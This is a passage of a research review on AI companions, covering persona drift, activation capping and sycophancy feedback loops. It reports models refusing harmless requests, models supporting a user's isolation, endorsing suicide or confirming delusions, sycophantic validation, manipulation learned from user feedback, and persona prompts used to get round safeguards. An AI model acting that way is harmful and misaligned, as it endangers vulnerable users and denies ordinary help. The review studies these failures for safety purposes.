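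Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth can make models worse. When they retrained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, most of the losses disappeared. But warm training still lowered scores on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states elsewhere. The scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. For all three models, the version with a tone matched to the subject scored higher than the warm version. The test has only 125 questions, and the researchers didn't train a version with the original tone this time, so the result is only suggestive.

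Their experiments with instructions gave less consistent results. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything cut its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instruction halved Llama's score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it to reason. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave GPT-4o-mini its best trivia score. A companion could follow that instruction when a lonely user asks about the dose of a medicine. It would help less with Ines's question about her friends, which is both emotional and practical.

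None of the instructions eliminated sycophancy. Even with the best one, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user in 89.0% of the test questions and Llama in 77.2%. Rates this high leave little room for a warm tone to raise them further, so the test may be poor at detecting such an effect.

Shi and colleagues also found that emotion can make a model more careful. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions, and honesty scores rose in every version of the two models they tested. But Llama's medical reasoning got worse, with the score falling from 43% to 29% in the version that had not been retrained. Llama sometimes directed people to crisis support without answering their medical question. A companion can therefore fail an upset user by being too cautious as well as too agreeable.

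### Reasoning as the character

A companion's character has motives as well as a warm tone, and some researchers are training models to reason from those motives because ordinary reasoning makes for dull fiction. *Thinking in Character* reports that a model reasoning step by step tends to forget its role and concentrate on the task, and that its thoughts become formal and logical when the character's would be vivid.

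In the first stage of the remedy, a strong reasoning model writes in-character thoughts for many scenes, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. In the second, training examples reward the smaller model for reasoning factually in analytical scenes and from the character's knowledge in vivid ones, and penalise it for the reverse. A confession of loneliness looks more like a vivid scene than an analytical one, so a companion trained this way would probably respond to it from the character's point of view.

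The method improved role-play on standard benchmarks, and scores for morality did not fall. When the researchers forced a model to keep reasoning in the ordinary way for longer, it became much worse at playing its role but got the highest score of any version for keeping its moral stance steady (4.96, against 4.82 for the in-character method). This is a small difference on one measure, but it suggests that some of the reasoning habits that make role-play worse may also support good judgement.

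*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists virtual companionship among the uses of role-playing models. Its method has the model think in the first person, as the character, in three steps. The model first works out what is happening in the scene, including the other person's hidden concerns and state of mind. It then works out how the character feels about this, keeping the character's biases and blind spots, and decides how much of the feeling to show, hide or use against the other person. Finally, it chooses a goal the character would naturally have at that moment, such as to comfort, provoke or dominate, even if it is a poor choice.

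A second model scores these thoughts during training. It is instructed to reward goals that fit the character, "not what a perfectly rational or morally ideal character would do". It is also instructed that a flawed character should not think "like an omniscient therapist". Separate instructions for scoring the spoken reply call for emotional intelligence, social awareness and an opening that invites the user to continue.

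The training also favours the words that depend most on the character. For each token, Xu and colleagues calculate

s = H(without the character card) − H(with the card)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. If s is close to zero, the card made little difference to the model's uncertainty at that point. If its size is 0.1 or more, the method treats the token as specific to the character. When a reply scores above the average of five attempts, these tokens get 10% to 20% more credit than the others. When it scores below average, they get 10% less blame. The aim is to stop the model from falling back on bland phrases that would suit anyone.

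A companion trained with this method might notice a danger without acting on it well. It might be unusually good at recognising that Ines is lonely, because the scoring rewards close attention to her state of mind. But it would then decide what to do about her loneliness based on what Marek wants, and Marek is jealous of Ana. The three steps don't include setting Marek aside and considering what would be good for Ines. If his jealous answer scored badly, the words that sounded most like him would also be penalised least.

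That argument is based on the design, and no experiment has confirmed it. Both papers test how well models play fictional characters. Neither measures harm to users or includes users who are distressed, deluded or dependent. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, the model's morality score rose slightly, from 4.87 to 4.92, so learning to think as flawed characters did not obviously corrupt it. The caution a model learned in earlier training may survive when it plays a role. Novelists can think like a villain without becoming one, but the comparison is limited because a companion's users, unlike a novel's readers, can ask the character for advice.

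### Why the choice of character matters

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found a more complicated pattern than a loss of judgement that appears with every character and lasts for the whole conversation. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and tastes, and others were ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one to see how the answers changed.

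At the start of a conversation, models in character answered more harmful questions than the same models without a character. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these questions and moved back towards their normal behaviour. For example, one model playing Lestat at first gave practical hints when asked how to kill a person painfully, but refused the same question after 102 rounds. The characters also faded over the same period, as the number of word patterns that distinguished models in character from those without one fell by 41%. The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character.

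The interviews, which are closer to companion chat, also made the models refuse more harmless questions. One model playing the teenager Juno MacGuff wouldn't give Minnie Mouse's address, while the same model without a character explained that Minnie lives in a cartoon. A companion that behaved like this could become safer over time but also more frustrating, because it would stop sounding like its character and refuse harmless requests.

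Commercial companions may not become safer in the same way. In an app with a context window as small as Chai's, a long conversation can't dilute the character card much. The users in the experiment also asked scripted questions and never became upset or attached. Research on the "Assistant Axis", a measure of how closely a model's internal activity matches its assistant persona, suggests that emotional conversations can pull a model away from that persona.

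A character can also make a model more cautious. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas, mostly experts in subjects such as mathematics and writing. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests the model refused on the JailbreakBench test from 53.2% to 70.9%. On a broad knowledge exam, however, expert personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% when the description was very short, and to 66.3% when it was long. Longer descriptions also produced the largest gains in safety. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts, and they propose using personas only when they help.

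This is almost the reverse of the Oxford result, in which warm models refused as often as before but made more mistakes when they answered. The difference makes sense if a persona mainly strengthens the behaviour it describes, which is refusing for a safety monitor and validating for a supportive friend. Refusing a trick request for harmful instructions is also much easier than recognising that a user is becoming isolated, so adding a line about safety to Marek's card wouldn't necessarily make him a good judge of Ines's situation.

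The line might do nothing if the underlying model lacks the caution it is meant to bring out. Hu and colleagues also tested two models that other developers had retrained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. The retraining material contained no safety examples, and training on it had removed the models' earlier tendency to refuse. Neither model refused any of the harmful requests, whichever persona it was given.

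## Do models lose their usual caution when a user is distressed?

Some models do, at least in simulations. In January 2026, researchers reported that emotional conversations can move a model away from its assistant persona, and that in a few of these conversations the model then encouraged isolation or suicide. They tracked the change from reply to reply by measuring activity inside the models. A later study suggests that distress alone tends to make models more careful, and that weaker models fail mainly when the distressed user also has delusions.

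### Finding the assistant persona inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text so far and influence the next word. Researchers can record the activations while an open model runs and average them over many replies. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction, the change that would turn one typical pattern into the other.

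Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this method to the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they listed 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and oracle. Each role had five instructions for playing it. They combined each instruction with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they thought of people who take credit for others' work, to produce 1,200 replies per role. A separate model picked out the replies that expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those. They also averaged the activations over replies that each model gave as itself.

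The roles differed most along a similar direction in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were towards the other. The ordinary assistant was very close to the consultants' end. In Gemma, the romantic was among the five roles at the opposite extreme.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as

v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations over the fully played roles)

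A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in that direction. For example, in a model with only two activations, the assistant's average might be (5, 4) and the average role (1, 4). The difference is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. A reply with activations (2, 3) then has a position of 2, which is closer to the average role's position of 1 than to the assistant's position of 5.

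To check that position affects behaviour, the researchers changed the models' activations as they wrote, a technique called steering. When told to act as a software debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When it was also steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often made the models sound mystical and theatrical. Steering towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful replies to prompts designed to get round their safeguards.

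The assistant end of the axis is not especially cold. The researchers also steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had not had assistant training, and asked them to complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering them towards the assistant end produced more answers about supportive work such as therapy. "Supportive" was also among the five traits closest to Llama's assistant persona. A model can therefore be kind without moving far from the assistant end, so the Oxford result about warmth and the drift described below may have different causes.

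### What moves a model away

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation changes a model's position by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each of these four domains, they invented five users with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The three open models they tested received no instructions or character card.

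The models stayed near the assistant persona during coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The researchers call this movement persona drift, and it happened with all three models and all three simulated users. The messages that moved the models most included demands that the model describe its inner experience, requests to write in a particular voice, and disclosures of vulnerability, such as one from a user whose hands had shaken badly in a pottery class. Someone like Ines might send Marek all three kinds of message in one evening.

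The underlying analysis gives less support to the idea of a steady drift than Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, suggests in its own account. The researchers converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into numerical summaries of their meaning, then tested how well the latest message predicted the position of the model's next reply. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

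Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. An apparent slow slide may therefore largely reflect the user's messages becoming more emotional as the evening goes on. One tearful message from Ines could move the model a long way at once, and a question about train times could then bring it most of the way back.

However, the 10% figure is weaker evidence against a slide than it seems. The size of a move depends on both the previous position and the new one, and the latest message gives limited information about the previous position. A direct test would check whether adding the previous position improves the prediction, but the researchers used only the message. In one of their conversations, Qwen began in a role far from the assistant and returned gradually as the user asked practical questions. It had complied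 with earlier harmful requests, but once it was back in the assistant's usual range, it refused the next one in half of the attempts. The earlier conversation therefore seems likely to have some effect.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns of activation that distinguish a model immersed in role-play or storytelling from one replying as a detached assistant. In two smaller models, the assistant sometimes entered the immersed state when users expressed strong emotion, without any instruction to play a character, and its replies became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma 3 4B did this immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B did it over several turns. A developer who checks only for gradual change could miss a sudden change like Gemma's.

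### From drift to harm

In one case study by Lu and colleagues, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen supported the withdrawal, presented itself as a companion who would always be there, and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, Llama was cautious at first with a user who was becoming attached to it, but later claimed to have a special connection with them. Anthropic describes it as gradually taking on the role of a romantic companion. When the user hinted at suicide, Llama endorsed the idea. Llama had no character card, so it took on a role like Marek's without being told to.

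Both models moved away from the assistant persona as these conversations went on. The same thing happened when a user became convinced they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. Qwen first hedged, then encouraged the belief, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. But these are a handful of conversations in which a person or another model imitated the sort of user likely to cause trouble. They show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

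The researchers tested the link between distance and harm more systematically, though without distressed users. They started 2,750 conversations by giving a model one of the 275 roles and asking an unrelated question. They then tried each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, after every opening. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied (r = 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies (the square of r).

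Much of the rest may depend on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Distance from the assistant therefore seems to make harm possible but not inevitable, and a model playing a gentle character could be far from the assistant and still refuse.

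The experiments don't directly link distress to harm. One shows that emotional conversation increases distance, and another shows that distance created by a role instruction is associated with greater compliance with harmful requests. Only the case studies connect distress, distance and harm in the same conversation. Refusing to help with ransomware also takes a different kind of judgement from recognising that someone is in danger.

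Research on role-play companions also suggests that the kind of character matters. *Beyond Her* (2026), which tracked the moods of participants with different levels of distress and anxiety, reports that mentor and supportive-friend characters improved short-term mood in every group. Results for romantic companions were mixed. The group with several combined risks had the lowest average mood and a slight fall, while the most anxious group improved. Neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level. Mood just after a chat is also a poor measure of safety, because a reply that encourages dependence can feel comforting.

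### Distress with and without delusion

Distress alone does not seem to remove a model's caution. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found that, in conversations without delusions, models became more likely to suggest help as the user's distress increased. The study used 30 simulated users based on features of 40 real cases in which chatbots had reportedly reinforced delusions. Each user had 16-turn conversations with six models and became more distressed until they expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. The researchers ran every conversation in two versions, one with distress alone and one that added a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was sentient.

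When distress was the only factor, the models suggested seeking help more often as the distress grew. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 started early and did so in nearly every reply once distress was moderate. The weaker open models mostly waited until the user mentioned harm, and some did badly even then. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model suggested help at least once during the final phase in only 37% of conversations.

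Adding a delusion lowered Qwen's figure to 11% and lowered the figure for OLMo, another small model, from 66% to 22%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested help more often when the user was deluded. However, Llama also confirmed the user's delusion in 41% of its replies, while the two commercial models did so in under 5%. Llama was also the model that endorsed suicide in the case study above, so its problem may be agreeing with what users say more than failing to suggest help.

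The weaker models could recognise the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues told models to assess it before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 94% to 100% of the final turns without a delusion and in 88% to 99% of those with one. Even after recognising the distress, they often failed to act on it. Marek's jealous reply could have come from the same failure or from missing the risk. The experiment can't show whether the models would have recognised the distress without being asked.

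The failures were more closely linked to accepting the user's premises than to comforting the user. When the user was deluded, longer runs of replies that accepted those premises were associated with fewer suggestions of help (r = −0.44), but when the user was only distressed, they were associated with slightly more (r = 0.26). This is worrying for companions because role-play consists largely of accepting premises. A model that has spent eight months agreeing that Marek is a baker with a jealous streak may be less likely to challenge the next thing Ines tells it. Nobody has tested that directly, and these simulated conversations did not include a companion character.

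### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues propose keeping a model near its assistant persona by adjusting its activations whenever they move too far away. They call this activation capping, although for the assistant end of the axis it works as a minimum. The rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h on the axis. The cap, τ, is the lowest position allowed.

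In the two-activation model with v = (1, 0) and a cap of 5, a reply with activations (2, 3) has a position of 2, which is 3 below the cap. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v adds 3 in the assistant's direction. The activations become (5, 3), so the position rises to 5 and the second activation stays the same. If the position were 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 would be 0, and the rule would change nothing.

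The cap had to cover more than one layer to be effective. The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the cap near the average position of the model's ordinary assistant replies. Across 1,100 prompts that used personas to get round safeguards, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's account gives roughly 50%. Without steering, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% fall would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

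The cap made replies safer without lowering the model's scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The emotional intelligence test matters because a cap that made the model bad at understanding feelings would be useless in a companion. But that test had only 171 questions, and none of the tests measured whether the model could still play an engaging character over months.

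No comparable figure exists for distressed users. The researchers replayed their case studies with the same user messages and the cap switched on. Qwen gave emotional support and suggested contact with other people, and Llama treated the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The researchers don't present these replies as the best response to someone at risk. Because the user messages were fixed, the replays also don't show how a real user would react to a better reply. A user might feel relieved, or angry at a companion that had suddenly become careful.

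Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) had less success in moving a model back. *ContextEcho* studied persona drift after long coding sessions, using questions such as which programming language the model liked best. A model in its assistant persona usually replies that it has no preferences, while a drifted one may pick Python. In one long session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the drift appeared early and didn't build up. Its measured size depended heavily on which model did the scoring.

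When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis, its activations returned towards the assistant end, but its answers didn't become more like an assistant's, and their score fell slightly. The researchers steered at a single layer, whereas the activation caps that worked covered several, so the result doesn't refute capping. It does show that activations near the assistant end don't guarantee good behaviour. Some drift, such as preferring Python, is also harmless, so a model could drift in this sense without becoming less cautious with a user in trouble.

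### Why companions are a harder case

The drift experiment began with models in their assistant persona, but a companion's character card moves the model away from that persona before the user has typed anything. Nobody knows whether Ines's distress would then move it further away or bring it back. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models gradually lose their assigned characters over long conversations, which would bring it back, but the simulated users in their study were calm.

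The models tested were mid-sized and well behind the best commercial systems, and they either had no training in step-by-step reasoning or ran with reasoning switched off. The stronger results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that newer models may handle the same conversations better, at least as ordinary assistants. But people who run companions on their own computers often use mid-sized or smaller models, so the older results still matter for them.

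A cap calculated from English conversations might also work poorly in a Chinese companion app such as MiniMax's Xingye. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that the Chinese axis is an outlier. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, its average similarity to the axes of other languages is 0.509, while those axes average 0.785 with one another. A company that rents its model from another developer usually can't apply a cap because it has no access to the activations.

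The larger problem is that a companion is supposed to leave the assistant persona. Steering a model towards the assistant makes it more reluctant to take on roles, so a cap set at the level of ordinary assistant replies could make Marek sound like a polite assistant instead of a baker. Many users would then lose the character they came for. An alarm based on distance from the assistant could also go off whenever Marek was in character. It would need to measure distance from Marek's normal position instead, but it might then miss a jealous reply, because jealousy could be normal for him.

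There are some signs that a model can stay cautious while playing a character. In one replayed conversation, Qwen still accepted its assigned role under the cap but refused the harmful requests or redirected them to ethical alternatives. Danilov and colleagues found that role-played personas, including a janitor, a teacher and a dog, kept many of the internal features associated with the assistant, while characters in stories the model narrated did not. By strengthening some of those features, the researchers could make a persona adopt assistant-like habits, such as offering help, without losing its own identity.

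That suggests Marek could be made cautious, though the experiment used small models and simple one-line personas. A developer could set a looser cap for each character, or switch on a strict one only when a user seemed to be in danger. The looser cap might not prevent Marek's bad advice about Ana, and the strict one would work only if something recognised the danger first.

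## How could a user and a companion reinforce each other?

A user's distress can change how a model replies, and the reply can then change what the user believes, feels and writes next. If the user and the model each make the other more extreme, the conversation has become a feedback loop. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gave an early account of how this might happen, and *Nature Mental Health* published a revised version in 2026. The group includes Oxford psychiatrists and researchers at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The title refers to folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

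### What each side brings to the conversation

People tend to give more weight to information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). They also reason their way towards comforting conclusions and prefer the company of people like themselves. With chatbots, it also matters that people readily attribute feelings and intentions to things that don't have them, especially things that talk.

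On the model's side, Dohnány and colleagues list sycophancy, human-like design and an ability to adapt to the content of the conversation. Models also tend to sound fluent and confident whether or not they are right. In ordinary conversation, a speaker's confidence helps the listener judge how much to trust them, but a chatbot's is a much poorer guide.

A user looking for support for a suspicion is talking to a model that tends to provide it. The user takes the agreement as the opinion of a knowledgeable friend, becomes more certain, and writes a more certain message. That message becomes part of the text the model works from, so its next reply starts from a stronger version of the suspicion. This can happen even if the model believes nothing, because it only has to continue the conversation as someone who shared the suspicion would.

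Dohnány and colleagues illustrated the loop by simulating 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with one playing the user and the other the chatbot. In their example, the user's team hadn't invited them to lunch, and the user wondered whether this was deliberate. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.37, where 0 would mean no link), and more paranoia in a user message predicted more in the chatbot's reply (0.45).

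The simulation is weak evidence about people because the simulated user was a language model that adapts to the conversation, and the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, some of which encouraged paranoia. Two of the researchers report similar patterns among patients in their clinics, but Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common such loops are.

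### How a false belief could grow

Suppose Ines half suspects that her friend Ana only sees her out of pity. Ana takes a day to answer a message, and Ines mentions it to Marek, her AI companion. He tells her that a real friend would have replied sooner. The next night Ines remembers two other slow replies, because she is now looking for them, and Marek has three examples to agree with. By the weekend she is asking him what to do about Ana's pity, and almost any direct answer takes the pity for granted.

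Marek's persona can strengthen this loop in two ways. His jealousy gives the model a reason, within the fiction, to side against Ana. After eight months as Ines's boyfriend, he also sounds like someone who knows her. But a human-like character may not be more persuasive in general. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious was a poorer predictor. A plain assistant might therefore persuade Ines more than Marek could on a factual question.

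Memory can carry the belief from one evening to the next. If the software stores "Ana only sees Ines out of pity" without recording Ines's doubt, the next conversation begins with that conclusion. Constant availability removes another check. Ines can ask Marek at three in the morning, before she has slept or spoken to anyone else, and he will answer the tenth time as patiently as the first. A friend would probably get tired of the question, which might make Ines notice how often she asks it.

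Some users are likely to be more susceptible than others. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so a few agreeing replies might affect them more.

### How dependence could grow

Another loop can develop without any false belief. Ines comes home lonely, talks to Marek and feels better. On many evenings this may do her only good. But if she keeps cancelling on Ana to talk to him, Ana will eventually stop inviting her. Ines then has fewer people to see and more reason to open the app.

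Dohnány and colleagues think this loop could be especially strong for people with social anxiety. A chatbot won't reject them and has no needs they must accommodate. That makes it easier company than a person, but it also gives them less practice at socializing, which they find hard. The researchers compare this to a badly chosen target at work, because relief tonight is easy to measure and pursue, while a better life in a year is not.

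An affectionate persona can also make a user feel guilty about leaving. If Marek has just told Ines how much he missed her, logging off feels unkind. His stored memories of her make him harder to replace, because a new friend would have to learn everything from the beginning, and he is available at all hours, which no friend can be.

The loop could also run in a healthier direction. If Marek helped Ines plan an apology to Ana, Ines might end up with more human contact. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies that link heavy chatbot use to loneliness and dependence, particularly among the most isolated participants, but loneliness could be causing the heavy use.

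The two loops can strengthen each other. Ana is the person most likely to tell Ines that the story about pity is nonsense, so losing touch with her removes a check on that belief. The belief also gives Ines another reason to stay away from Ana. Believing that Marek is conscious and loves her could strengthen both loops.

### The arithmetic of agreement

A small calculation shows how quickly mild agreement can add up. Suppose Ines starts out 10% sure that Ana pities her, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. She treats each agreeing reply as evidence at 1.5 to 1, meaning she assumes that Marek is one and a half times as likely to agree if the belief is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, then multiplies her odds by 1.5 after each reply:

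odds after n agreeing replies = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

She is 14% sure after one reply, 46% sure after five and about 86% sure after ten, because she mistakenly treats replies from the same agreeable source as independent evidence. If Marek would have agreed either way, his agreement isn't evidence, so the correct multiplier is 1 and she should stay at 10%. Even a multiplier of 1.1 would take her to 22% after ten replies.

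Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, developed this idea into a full model of a conversation. Their imaginary user applies Bayes' rule perfectly and wants to know which of two statements is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

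1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current belief suggests. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she takes that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
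4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

With these settings, each reported fact shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, as each of Marek's replies does. The user reaches 99% confidence in the false statement once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues counted this as a catastrophic delusional spiral. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level.

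An impartial chatbot almost never caused a spiral. Making 10% of replies sycophantic raised the rate significantly, and at 100%, half of the users became convinced of the falsehood. The other half became convinced of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way early on. Each reply supported the user's latest opinion, which made the user more likely to voice it again, even though the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone of either side.

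The researchers also tested a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every level above zero. So in the model, agreeing with the user adds to the harm done by false information alone.

### Why truth and warnings may not be enough

Chandra and colleagues then stopped the sycophantic chatbot from inventing facts, though it could still choose which true one to report. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy. A fact chosen at random supports the false belief 40% of the time, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of two facts does (1 − 0.6²). When the user voices that belief, a chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact can therefore make the evidence seem to favour it without lying. For example, if Ana answered late but also remembered Ines's birthday, Marek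 can mention only the late answer.

They also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out both how often it is and what is true. This helped a great deal, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals became less common because constant flattery is easy to spot and ignore. Moderate flattery is harder to deal with because some of the replies are informative and the user can't tell which.

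Combining the two measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. A warned user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect. The researchers compare this to a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to present, which may lead a judge to convict more often even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

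The user is "ideal" only in how she reasons. She has one source of information and can't ring a friend, check a library or drop the subject. Most users can, so the model fits an isolated person best. She also starts out 50% confident in the belief, which is very high for an outlandish one. The researchers report that a more sceptical starting point leads to fewer spirals but leaves the overall pattern unchanged. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or illness, but it can't be used to estimate how often real users spiral. It also covers only beliefs, so it leaves out the withdrawal from other people that the dependence loop describes.

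*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler mechanism. The chatbot draws its examples from the user's current guess instead of from the world, so each new example seems to confirm the guess. The user grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth. This doesn't depend on confirmation bias, because the chatbot selects the evidence before the user sees it.

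### What history and memory do to agreement

Both mathematical models assume that a chatbot responds to what the user has revealed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested that assumption with real conversations. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State University, had 38 American students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. They sent an average of 90 messages each.

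The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile that software had extracted from that history. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

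The table gives the results from Jain and colleagues. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

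For three of the models, a brief profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the models treated agreement as a form of personalisation. If so, the wording of that instruction matters as much as the memory, and a companion's developer could change the wording fairly easily. GPT 5.1's result shows that memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

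Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of similar length also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain suggests in Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

The content of the conversation mattered more in a separate test of political explanations, which used only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference, but explanations moved closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views. Explanations were rated about a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model understood the student's views very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all.

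The study is good evidence for one half of the feedback loop, in which a user's history changes the model's replies. It didn't test whether those replies then changed the students' beliefs. The students were also using a general assistant for tasks such as coursework and recipes, so the results may not apply to someone who has had months of intimate conversation with a companion. Jain and colleagues expect longer use to produce stronger effects, but they haven't tested this.

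### The slower loop through training

A loop can also run through the model's training. Users reward replies they like, the developer trains the next version on those rewards, and every user then gets that version. Marek might become more agreeable with Ines because thousands of strangers liked agreeable replies.

The clearest public example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

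The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked useful by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. It didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

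User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

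OpenAI caught this change within days because it was abrupt. A gradual shift over several versions could be harder to notice, particularly if the company compared each version only with the one before. A company that trains its companion on session length would also find such a shift hard to notice, since dependence and enjoyment can both make sessions longer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users developed harmful, targeted behaviour. The researchers also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This overlap suggests a link, but most companies don't disclose enough about their training for a fair comparison.

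### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

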